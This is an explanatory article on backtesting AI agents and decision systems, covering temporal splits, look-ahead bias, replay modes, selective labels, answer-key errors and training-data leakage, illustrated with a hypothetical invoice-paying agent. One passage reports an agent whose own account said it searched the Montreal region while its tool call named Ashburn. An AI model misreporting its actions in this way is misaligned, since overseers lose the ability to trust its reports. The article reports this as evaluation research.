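# Testing AI agents on past cases and with artificial noise

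## How does testing on past cases and with artificial noise work?

Backtesting means running a decision system on past cases with known outcomes to estimate how well it will decide new ones. A decision system is any software that takes the facts of a case and returns a decision or an action, such as a credit-scoring formula, a fraud filter, or a program that approves invoices. Operators often also rerun the same cases with small artificial errors in the inputs and count how many decisions change.

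Much of the recent work on both tests concerns AI agents. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) running in a loop in which it observes its environment, plans, calls tools, updates a memory, checks the results and repeats. A tool can be a database lookup, a web search or an instruction to a payment system. Agents are harder to test than a formula because they may decide the same case differently on two runs, and because they gather some of the facts behind their decisions themselves.

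In a backtest, the system gets only the information that was available on the day of the case. Testers score its answer against a reference answer, which is the one they count as correct given what they know now. Replay means running a new system on the recorded inputs of an earlier one, so testers can compare the two systems' decisions even without a reference answer. Synthetic noise means artificial changes to inputs or tool results, such as a reworded request, a date in another format or a lookup that times out.

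Both kinds of test are older than AI agents. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) set out a method for checking banks' market risk models by comparing actual trading results with the risk figures the models had produced. The Committee noted that many banks already made such comparisons routinely, and later standards have superseded the text. In a similar exercise called hindcasting, weather forecasters start a model from the conditions of a past date and compare its forecast with the weather that followed. The noise test comes from fault injection in engineering, which means breaking a part on purpose, or feeding it a false reading, to see whether the rest of the machine keeps working. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests of agents on this tradition, and its examples include the US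 requirement to test aviation sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

### What "trustworthy" means here

An operator who calls a system trustworthy based on these tests means that its decisions match known outcomes and do not change for irrelevant reasons. Accuracy measures only the first of these. Suppose two systems are both 98% accurate, each getting 40 of 2,000 cases wrong. One fails on a different 40 in each run. The other fails on the same 40 every time, so its operators can learn to send cases of that kind to a person.

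Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They test whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions (consistency), and whether its performance holds up when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in another order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" (robustness). They also measure whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success, and how much harm its failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can shift with the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and how the testers chose the held-back cases.

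Deciding which changes are irrelevant takes judgement. Writing "3 March" as "03/03" should not alter a payment, but changing the amount from $9,990 to $10,010 may properly alter it if invoices above $10,000 need a second signature. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, asks testers to specify before the test which decisions should stay the same and which may change. The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes between two runs. It means little without a rerun on unchanged inputs for comparison.

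### The invoice example

A hypothetical company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details, then either pays the invoice or holds it for a person to review. Before letting the agent make real payments, the operators test it on 2,000 past invoices. Auditors have already checked all of them and found 12 that should have been held, for reasons such as a duplicate invoice or an altered account number. The agent decides 1,960 of the 2,000 correctly, or 98%.

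| | Called for a hold | Called for payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Agent pays | 2 | 1,950 | 1,952 |
| Total | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |

A program that pays every invoice unread would get 1,988 of the 2,000 right, or 99.4%. That is 28 more than the agent, though the program never stops a bad invoice. It scores this well because the base rate (the share of all cases that have the feature of interest) is low, at 12 bad invoices in 2,000, or 0.6%. Overall accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how good invoices are handled.

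Splitting the score in two fixes this. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of bad invoices that the agent holds (10 of 12, or 83%). Specificity is the share of good invoices that it pays (1,950 of 1,988, or 98.1%). The program that pays everything has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero, because it catches no bad invoices. Because the base rate of bad invoices is so low, reviewing the held invoices is tedious even with the agent's high specificity, since 38 of the 48 have nothing wrong with them.

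*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build working agents, includes a task very close to this one, with 60 scored invoices. Accuracy and recall each count for 30% of the mark, because missing a bad invoice is the costly error in accounts payable. The other 40% is for naming the right fault and giving a reason that a reviewer could act on. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) instead used 1,980 synthetic invoice-reconciliation cases to measure how reliably language models call their tools. Designers choose the share of bad invoices in a synthetic set, so an accuracy figure from it does not apply to a company with a different share.

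The 83% is also much less certain than the 98%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are plausible given the observed result, and for 10 out of 12 the exact 95% interval runs from about 52% to 98%. An agent that catches only 52% of bad invoices in the long run would still catch 10 or more out of 12 about one time in forty, and one that catches 98% would catch 10 or fewer about as rarely. The interval for specificity is narrow, roughly 97.4% to 98.6%, because it is based on 1,988 cases. Adding thousands more good invoices would not narrow the interval for sensitivity, which is based on the 12 bad ones. That interval also assumes that the 12 are independent of one another, so if five of them came from one fraudster using one trick, the evidence is even weaker. Whether 83% would be good enough, even if it were certain, depends on the company's accuracy threshold, the score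 it requires before letting the agent work.

### Running a backtest

The tester first chooses a cut-off date. Developers may use everything before it to write the agent's instructions, pick worked examples and adjust its limits. The 2,000 test invoices all come from after that date. *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this a temporal split, and says testers pick the date either by calendar units (the last six months, for example) or to get a certain proportion of test cases.

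The developers then have to keep the later cases out of development entirely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a later period reserved in this way a temporal holdout. This rule is easy to break. If a team runs the backtest, reads the two missed invoices, rewrites the instructions and runs the backtest again, it has used its test set for development, and the second score will overstate how well the agent performs.

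Choosing test invoices at random can give misleading results when cases close together in time resemble each other. Suppose a fraudster sends six invoices with the same false account number in one week. A random split might put four of them in development and two in the test. The agent would then catch those two because its developers had already seen the trick, whereas in actual use the trick would have been new. Random selection is still simpler than splitting by date, and it allows cross-validation, in which every case takes a turn in the test set.

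*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared random and chronological splits of data recorded every second on a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Across ten random 80:20 splits, the standard deviation of each model's test error stayed below 0.08 litres an hour. When the data was split by date instead, the ranking of the two families of models reversed, and a wide gap opened between training and test scores for the ensembles of decision trees. Under a random split, nearly every test reading has its neighbours in time among the training data, so a model can score well by filling in gaps, and repeating the split doesn't correct this. *TabReD* (2024) found a milder effect on datasets such as house sales and delivery times. XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, lost part of its lead over simple neural networks when the test cases came later than the training cases.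 Both results concern models that learn from tables of numbers, but the same thing can happen with an agent that isn't trained on a company's invoices, because its developers learn from those invoices.

Testers also have to rebuild the inputs as they stood on the day. The company's database shows an invoice from 10 January as it looks now, with the status "disputed", a credit note from March and the supplier's new bank account, so an agent that reads this record can see how the case turned out. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) works through an example from computer operations. At 19:05 the record of a payments failure had the status "acknowledged", three timeline entries and no root cause. By the end of the evening it had the status "resolved", ten entries and a full explanation. Testers who grade against the final record will mark "resolved" as the right answer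 for 19:05, when the correct answer is "acknowledged". Leaving out records created after 19:05 does not help, because the later facts were added to a record that already existed.

Sahu and Arora remove later information in two stages. First, fixed rules delete every sub-entry with a later date and blank every value with a later timestamp, along with any value that depends on it, such as the duration of an incident that is still open. A language model then handles undated information by inferring statuses and rewriting descriptions that mention later events. The researchers run this second stage in advance and store the results so that variation in the model's output cannot affect the scores. They leave open how to check that the rewritten text is faithful to the past.

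Finance researchers call this failure look-ahead bias. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) state that a decision may depend only on information available when it is made. They warn that documents often change while keeping their original publication date, so filtering a search by date is not enough, and they recommend archived snapshots. The choice of cases can also introduce survivorship bias. A test on companies that still exist leaves out those that went bankrupt, and a test on current suppliers leaves out those that the company dropped for cheating. Of 164 papers on language models in finance, Kong and colleagues found 44 that acknowledged look-ahead bias and two that mentioned survivorship bias. Rebuilding the inputs also does not remove what a language model learned in training about later events. This is another form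 of leakage, the general term for later information that reaches the system under test.

Once the inputs are ready, the testers freeze the system. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) recommends fixing the version of the dataset, the instructions, the model settings, the software libraries, the stand-ins for tools and the graders, so that a difference between two scores has only one possible source. Recording a setting does not ensure that the model used it. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero (the setting that makes output least random), but the requests omitted the temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default.

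During the run, the testers clear the agent's memory between cases so that the order of the cases cannot affect the results. They also record every attempt, including those that a retry later replaced. Scoring can also introduce errors. When Khatchadourian's software could not find a permitted decision in a model's output, it filled in the last label on the list, and readers cannot tell from the logs which decisions it filled in. In the invoice example, software that filled in "pay" would give a completely broken agent a score of 99.4%.

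### Three ways to replay an agent

Unlike a formula, which needs only a table of inputs, an agent gathers facts by calling tools as it runs, so testers must decide how to handle those calls. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) distinguish three modes of replay: narrate, mock and live. They had not yet tested the scheme across varied workloads.

Narrating means reading through the old record without running anything. A reviewer follows what the agent looked up, concluded and did. This is useful for investigating a bad payment, but it doesn't show how a new version would behave. The reasons in the record are also the agent's own account, which can be wrong. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had named Ashburn, so they log tool calls separately, where the agent cannot edit them.

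Mock replay reruns an agent's reasoning on recorded tool results. The new agent receives the same purchase order and delivery note as the old one, so a different decision must come from the developers' change or from the model's own variability. To tell these apart, *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) runs an investing agent on recorded inputs with its old and new instructions, and also reruns the old instructions as a baseline. An experiment costs tens of dollars. Mock replay is the natural choice for a backtest on 2,000 old invoices.

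Replaying recorded replies fails when the new agent asks for something that the old one never did. If the new version checks suppliers against a company register, for example, the record holds no reply. Song also points out that a system that plays back replies in a fixed sequence will return the wrong document if the agent makes two harmless lookups in reverse order. Matching each reply to the content of the request fixes the ordering problem, but it doesn't help when the agent takes a path that nobody recorded. Testers then need a simulator, which has its own blind spots.

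Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, three times on each of 50 synthetic data-repair cases. The three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. A fixed sequence of replies would have failed in most cases, even though the agent hadn't changed.

Testers can also mix recorded and running parts. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record every model call, tool call and routing decision, then replay some from the record and run the others with new code. One of their six incidents is an invoice sent in the wrong currency. The test keeps the model's original request, runs the invoice tool with a new currency check, and passes if the check intervenes. They planted 192 small faults in the protective code of the six tools. Partial replay caught 51, while full replay, which takes every reply from the record, caught none because the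 tools never ran. No test built on these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 faults that partial replay missed, because each recording exercises only one input. The other 31 changed incidental output but still blocked the unsafe action. The incidents are tiny and their models simulated, so the counts are better evidence of which faults the method can catch than of how often it would succeed on real agents.

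In live replay, the agent works through the old case with today's tools. This is a good way to check whether connections and permissions still work, or whether a past fault has gone away. It is less suitable for scoring old decisions, because records have changed since then. The old invoice is now marked "paid", so an agent that holds it as a duplicate is right today but wrong by the reference answer. A live payment tool could also make a real payment. Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive tool at a sandbox, an isolated copy where its actions have no effect outside.

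*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds two stages after replay to gather evidence about current cases. In a shadow run, the new system decides incoming cases while the old one keeps control. In a canary release, the new system takes control of a small share of incoming cases.

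## What if the record does not show the right answer?

The invoice example is unusual because auditors had checked all 2,000 invoices, so testers knew which 12 should have been held. Most companies have no such list and must get their reference answers elsewhere. Sometimes a later event settles the case, as when a borrower defaults or a supplier's bank reports a fraud. Sometimes testers pay experts to judge each case. The cheapest option is to use the decision somebody made at the time, which is already in the database.

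A later fact doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can take months to emerge, and it reflects luck as well as judgement. A lender that approves a loan with a 3% chance of default hasn't made a mistake if the loan defaults. Experts can judge cases where no such fact emerges, but they are expensive and disagree with each other. Past decisions are plentiful, but they have a more basic fault.

### Copying the clerks

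Suppose nobody had audited the invoices, and testers marked the agent against what the company's clerks did. The clerks held eight of the 12 bad invoices and paid the other four, along with all the good ones. An agent that holds all 12 and pays the rest makes no errors, but it scores 1,996 out of 2,000 because the test counts the four extra holds as false alarms. An agent that copies the clerks pays four bad invoices and scores 100%. The test ranks the worse agent higher, and adding more cases won't help if the clerks made the same mistakes in those.

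Research on bail gives some idea of how often experienced people get such decisions wrong. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most of the overrides were no better than random. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a separate estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers only overrides.

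The remaining 10% of judges in the override study beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. So some human overrides improve on the algorithm's decision, possibly because the judge knew something that was not in the file. An answer key made of past decisions contains both these improvements and plain errors. Agreement with past decisions is therefore a poor way to score an agent, but disagreements are a good way to choose which cases an expert should look at.

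### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys that experts have checked can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, is in effect a backtest. In each task, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests taken from the original one. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI accepted it.

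OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention, and in 5.1% they had other faults. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

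The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 and all the other tasks were sound, a flawless model would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress. The 83.6% limit is not firm in practice, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model's training data had included the original fixes.

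The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. This selection also misses tests that are too lax, because they pass bad solutions that should count as failures. The invoice testers would have the same problem if they rechecked only the 40 cases where the agent and the answer key disagreed. Every correction would raise the agent's score, and nobody would find the invoices that both had got wrong. Testers also need to recheck a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

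OpenAI found lax tests when it audited SWE-bench Pro, the replacement benchmark it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review that relied on AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

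### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Sometimes the right answer is missing because an earlier decision prevented anyone from finding out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, he could look up whether the borrower repaid, but when they had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to look up. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case.

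Bail records have the same gap, since a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that testers can only compare predictions in such cases with the judge's decision, which brings back the trouble with copying. It adds that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

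Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this problem using records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would offend or fail to appear in court if released. They could compare the model with the judges because courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

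Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved. They have the model pick the ten riskiest of the 90 and treat those ten as jailed, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. Then they count the offences in each group of 80. No outcomes are missing, because the model picks only from people the lenient judge released.

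This comparison can't test a model's decision to release someone whom even lenient judges would jail. It also builds on the lenient judge's first ten choices, so if lenient judges are better than strict ones at spotting dangerous defendants, the model gets credit for their skill.

In one of the study's policy simulations, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The comparison between judges is not enough to support these figures, because jailing the same number of people but choosing them differently means releasing some whom the judges had jailed. The simulation must assume something about how those people would have behaved. Another objection is that judges may care about things the model doesn't predict, such as violence in particular or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues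 answer that every category of crime fell in their results, including violent crime, and that the model could achieve this while reducing racial disparities.

### Weighting the cases that someone checked

When past practice checked some kinds of case more often than others, testers can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. Each checked case counts for itself and for the similar cases that nobody checked. If $N$ is the total number of cases, $A$ is the set that auditors checked, $e_i$ is 1 when the agent got case $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability that auditors would check case $i$, the estimated error rate is

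$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in A}\frac{e_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose auditors had checked all 400 large invoices but only 160 of the 1,600 small ones.

| | Invoices | Checked | Agent errors found | Weight (1/p) | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 400 | 400 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Small | 1,600 | 160 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 560 | 22 | | 40 |

The raw error rate is 22 out of 560, or 3.9%. This overstates the error rate across all cases because large invoices, where the agent does worse, make up most of the checked cases but only a fifth of all cases. The weighted rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2.0%.

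Half of that estimate comes from errors in two small invoices. One error more or fewer among the 160 would move the overall rate to 2.5% or 1.5%. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 160 is about 0.15% to 4.4%, which puts the overall error rate between roughly 1.1% and 4.6%, a range that includes the uncorrected 3.9%. Weighting corrects the distortion from uneven checking, but it can't replace the information missing from the unchecked invoices.

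The method also fails if auditors chose cases for reasons that nobody wrote down. If they picked those 160 small invoices because something looked odd, the invoices contain more errors than average, and counting each one ten times overstates the error rate. Judges and loan officers also often act on unrecorded details. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such details leads to misleading evaluations, and notes that existing computer science methods mostly assume that the recorded data explains the past decisions.

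Even perfect records can't show how the agent did on cases that nobody checked. Suppose 300 of the small invoices were under $100 and auditors never opened them. Their $p_i$ is zero, so the weight $1/p_i$ is undefined. The 160 checked invoices then represent only the other 1,300 small ones, and the two errors among them imply about 16. Adding the 20 errors on large invoices gives about 36. The agent could have got any number of the remaining 300 wrong, from none to all of them, so the overall error rate lies somewhere between 1.8% and 16.8%, before allowing for chance.

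*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this situation is common where experts make the decisions, because they tend to treat some kinds of case the same way every time. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only if the recorded data account for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case had a real chance of being observed. Otherwise, it gives a range.

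D'Amour explains how wide that range is when testers compare an AI system with the people who made the original decisions, using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. For loans, the gap between the best and worst possible result is

$$(1+\ell)\times\Pr(\text{officer refuses and AI approves})$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of refusing a good borrower, measured against a cost of 1 for lending to a bad one. Each applicant whom officers refused but the AI would approve could be a bad borrower or a good one wrongly refused. If the two errors cost the same and these applicants make up 10% of the total, the comparison is uncertain by 20 percentage points. A randomised trial that gives two groups of officers different rules can narrow this uncertainty, because one group will approve some applicants whom the other would have refused, and their outcomes will be recorded.

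### How well do the corrections work for loans?

Lenders have struggled with this problem for decades. They call it reject inference when they guess how rejected applicants would have repaid. Some use a stand-in for the missing outcome. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia tested this practice with credit bureau records in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*. According to *Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025), some researchers think any gains in scoring models from reject inference are pure chance, while others see moderate improvements.

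To settle the matter, researchers need to know what happened when people whom a lender would normally refuse were given credit. *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik) used data on applicants, virtually all of whom had received credit. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, an online lender in Spain that approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally.

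Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to check several ways of estimating a scoring model's quality. One of their four measures was AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks borrowers at random and 1 for one that ranks every good borrower above every bad one. Estimates of AUC from testing on accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.123. Weighting was no better, at 0.128, though it helped slightly on the two measures that put more emphasis on costly errors, which the researchers consider the most important for decision-makers. Doubly robust estimation combines weights with a prediction of the missing outcomes and needs only one of the two to be right. It did worse than testing on accepted applicants alone on both measures where the researchers could apply it.

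Their own method was off by only 0.011 on AUC and also came closest on the other three measures. It treats each rejected applicant's old credit score as a probability of default, uses that probability to draw a random outcome, evaluates the model, and averages the results over many draws. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one lender, where several of the researchers worked at the time. Monedo's approvals were also fully automated, so its data recorded most of the reasons for a refusal. The method might not do as well at a bank whose staff often overrule the score.

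None of these checks would have been possible without the random loans. A company can similarly audit a small random share of every kind of invoice, including those under $100. This costs much less than lending to people who probably won't repay.

### Why an agent's record breaks

A loan application involves one decision, but an AI agent may take ten steps on a single invoice, and each step affects what it sees next. As with a refused loan, the record has no outcome for a step the old agent never took. If the old agent paid the invoice but the new one emails the supplier about a changed account number, nobody can tell what the new agent would have done after the reply, or whether the invoice would have been paid.

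If a new agent has a 90% chance of matching the old one at each step, they will still be on the same path after ten steps in only about 35% of cases ($0.9^{10}$). Even an unchanged agent can take a different path when rerun, as it did in Khatchadourian's repeated runs. The records that stay usable are probably the routine ones, where there is one obvious thing to do, so a score based on them may overstate how well the new agent performs.

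Weighting also works in principle for sequences of steps, but the probabilities multiply. If the old agent had a one in ten chance of taking the new agent's step at each of three points, a matching record gets a weight of 1,000, and a few such records will dominate the result. If the new agent emails a supplier and the old agent never did, there are no matching records, so testers would have to simulate the supplier's reply.

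## Could the system already know how the past cases ended?

Even if testers rebuild a case exactly as it stood on the day, a language model may use later information from its training. Developers train it on text collected up to a date called the training cutoff. If the case is older than that, the text may describe how it ended, even if it doesn't include the case itself. For example, a company's invoices are private, but the text may include news that a supplier later went bankrupt or was charged with billing fraud. An agent that delays paying that supplier's invoice because of the news is using a fact no clerk had at the time.

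The system can also learn later facts through search. Kong and colleagues point out that search engines rank pages using clicks and links, many of which postdate the case, so even a search limited to old documents favours those that later events made important. They cite Paleka and colleagues, who found that searches restricted to pre-2020 documents can return results shaped by the events at the US Capitol in 2021.

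Another model in the pipeline can also leak the outcome. Testers may use one to screen documents for later facts, or to rewrite records, as Sahu and Arora do. If that model has information about how the case ended, what it keeps may hint at the outcome. Kong and colleagues therefore apply the same date limit to a screening model as to the model under test.

### Why comparing scores across the cutoff fails

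Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on cases that ended before and after its training cutoff. They take a drop after the cutoff as a sign that the model had memorised the earlier outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check raises false alarms. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, and kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They then split each model's questions at the middle date, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half.

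They measured this with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 80% for an event that happens has a loss of 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always has a loss of 0.25. A model's score is the loss of a crowd of forecasters on the same question minus the model's loss. The two halves differed by as much as 0.061.

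Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model's training text may include the latest polls for an election held a month after the cutoff, but it may not even name the candidates for an election held a year after. This advantage is legitimate because the model is using only what was public before the event. Leakage also depends on where a case falls relative to the cutoff, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate it from recency. The explanation assumes that developers publish accurate cutoffs. If one of them had also trained on later text, part of its model's gap could be leakage, though a further comparison of the five models over a common period supported the published dates.

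Adding more cases to the backtest does not show how much leaked knowledge lowered the model's loss. Suppose its average loss is 0.15 on cases before the cutoff and 0.20 on cases after it. Without leakage, its loss on the earlier cases might still have been 0.15, and the whole gap would be due to recency. It might instead have been 0.20, in which case leakage lowered it by 0.05, or 0.30 if the earlier cases were harder. Thousands more cases would make the 0.15 estimate more precise, but the loss without leakage would still be unobserved.

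The observed loss $m$ is the honest loss $m_0$ minus the leakage $L$, and only $m$ can be measured from the scores. Zhang and Stadie prove that, with no further assumptions about honest performance, the average leakage could be anything from zero to $1-m$, which is 0.85 in this example. The upper end is absurd because, without leakage, the model would have to be certain and wrong about every case. Common sense can therefore narrow the range but can't produce a single figure. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because the earlier cases could have been harder, which would hide the leakage.

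### How much leaked knowledge inflates a score

A vague memory of an outcome can inflate a score almost as much as a perfect one. To see why, let $Y$ be the outcome (1 or 0) and $P_{\text{hon}}$ the forecast that the model would have made honestly. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves the forecast some fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome:

$$P=(1-w)P_{\text{hon}}+wY$$

Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives $P-Y=(1-w)(P_{\text{hon}}-Y)$. Squaring this gives a loss of $(1-w)^2b_0$, where $b_0=(P_{\text{hon}}-Y)^2$ is the honest loss. The inflation is the difference between the two losses:

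$$b_0-(1-w)^2b_0=b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose an event happened, and a model with no memory of the outcome would have given it a 40% chance. The model's squared-error loss would be 0.36. Perfect memory of the outcome would raise the forecast to 100% and cut the loss to zero, inflating the model's performance by the full 0.36. A vague memory that moved the forecast only halfway, to 70%, would cut the loss to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of the full inflation. Moving the forecast 30% of the way, to 58%, would produce 51% of it. The first part of the move reduces the loss most because squaring gives large errors more weight.

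By the same formula, if the forecast without leakage had been 90%, remembering the outcome would have reduced the error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. In the invoice example, the surprises are the 12 bad invoices, of which the agent caught ten. Suppose it caught two of those ten only because it recalled reports of fraud by the suppliers. Without that knowledge it would have caught 8 of 12, so its sensitivity would fall from 83% to 67%, while its overall accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97.9%.

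### Two ways to estimate the leakage

Testers can separate leakage from recency using information from outside the backtest, such as a known training cutoff. The system's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as cases get later, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the average loss rises abruptly there, the size of the jump is an estimate of the leakage.

This method works only if nothing else, such as the difficulty of the cases, changes abruptly at the cutoff, and if the tester has the right cutoff date. The jump will be too small if the training text includes little from the last weeks before the cutoff, or if the outcomes of many later cases were already obvious by then. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff. Extending it to cases from years earlier requires an assumption about how performance without leakage changes over time, which failed on the researchers'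 own coding data.

The other method uses a second model that has no leaked knowledge of the test cases, perhaps because its cutoff is earlier. Suppose the model under test scores 0.06 better on the earlier cases than on the later ones, and the clean model scores 0.04 better. The clean model's 0.04 must come from recency or a difference in difficulty, so the tester attributes the remaining 0.02 to leakage. The two models need not be equally good overall, but without leakage their scores must change over time in the same way. A weak clean model may show no recency effect, and the tester will then mistake the other model's entire recency effect for leakage.

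Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately putting outcomes in a model's training text. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, except that one copy's news-style documents about past forecasting questions stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64 across 988 questions. One document stating the outcome lowered the loss by about 0.01, 16 lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. Questions with no such document showed no effect. With 64 documents, the inflation was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the inflation on the hardest questions.

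The leaked copy showed a jump of 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the clean copy. The method found the leakage in the right place but overstated it, since the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the planted documents were "no", so the model leaned towards "no" on later questions too and scored worse on them. A jump at the cutoff can therefore reflect both better scores before it and worse scores after it.

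On real models, the results were mostly negative. Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with nearly clean models. In a separate test, five models had score gaps that looked like leakage, but none showed significant leakage after the researchers subtracted the gap of GPT-5, their matched model. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the leakage estimate for the main model to 0.055, as the theory predicts for a weak control. Even GPT-5 failed a later check of whether its honest performance changed over time in step with the main model's.

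These negative results don't rule out moderate leakage. The smallest effects that the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.11, and planting sixteen documents per question produced an effect of only about 0.04.

The researchers found one jump, of 0.078, at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when they compared the model's forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known. The estimate uses only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other, and a comparison with other developers' models gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is firmer for coding problems, where other researchers had already documented leakage. The share of problems solved by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about nine percentage points at each model's own cutoff, with no significant drop at the other dates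 tested.

### Leakage through search, and in backtests that agents build

Score comparisons can't show which facts leaked. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead split a model's written reasoning into single claims and look up the earliest date each was public. They weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast when that claim is added to different combinations of the others. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight on claims that became public after the date of the case.

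Three models answered 1,942 questions that resolved before every model's cutoff and 827 that resolved after it. In one condition, the models were only told to respect the date. In another, they could also search the web with a date filter. A third condition, TimeSPEC, added a checker that removed claims from after that date and built the final forecast from the rest.

| Leakage rate | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
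|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff: instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Before cutoff: filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Before cutoff: search and checker | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| After cutoff: instruction only | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After cutoff: filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| After cutoff: search and checker | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

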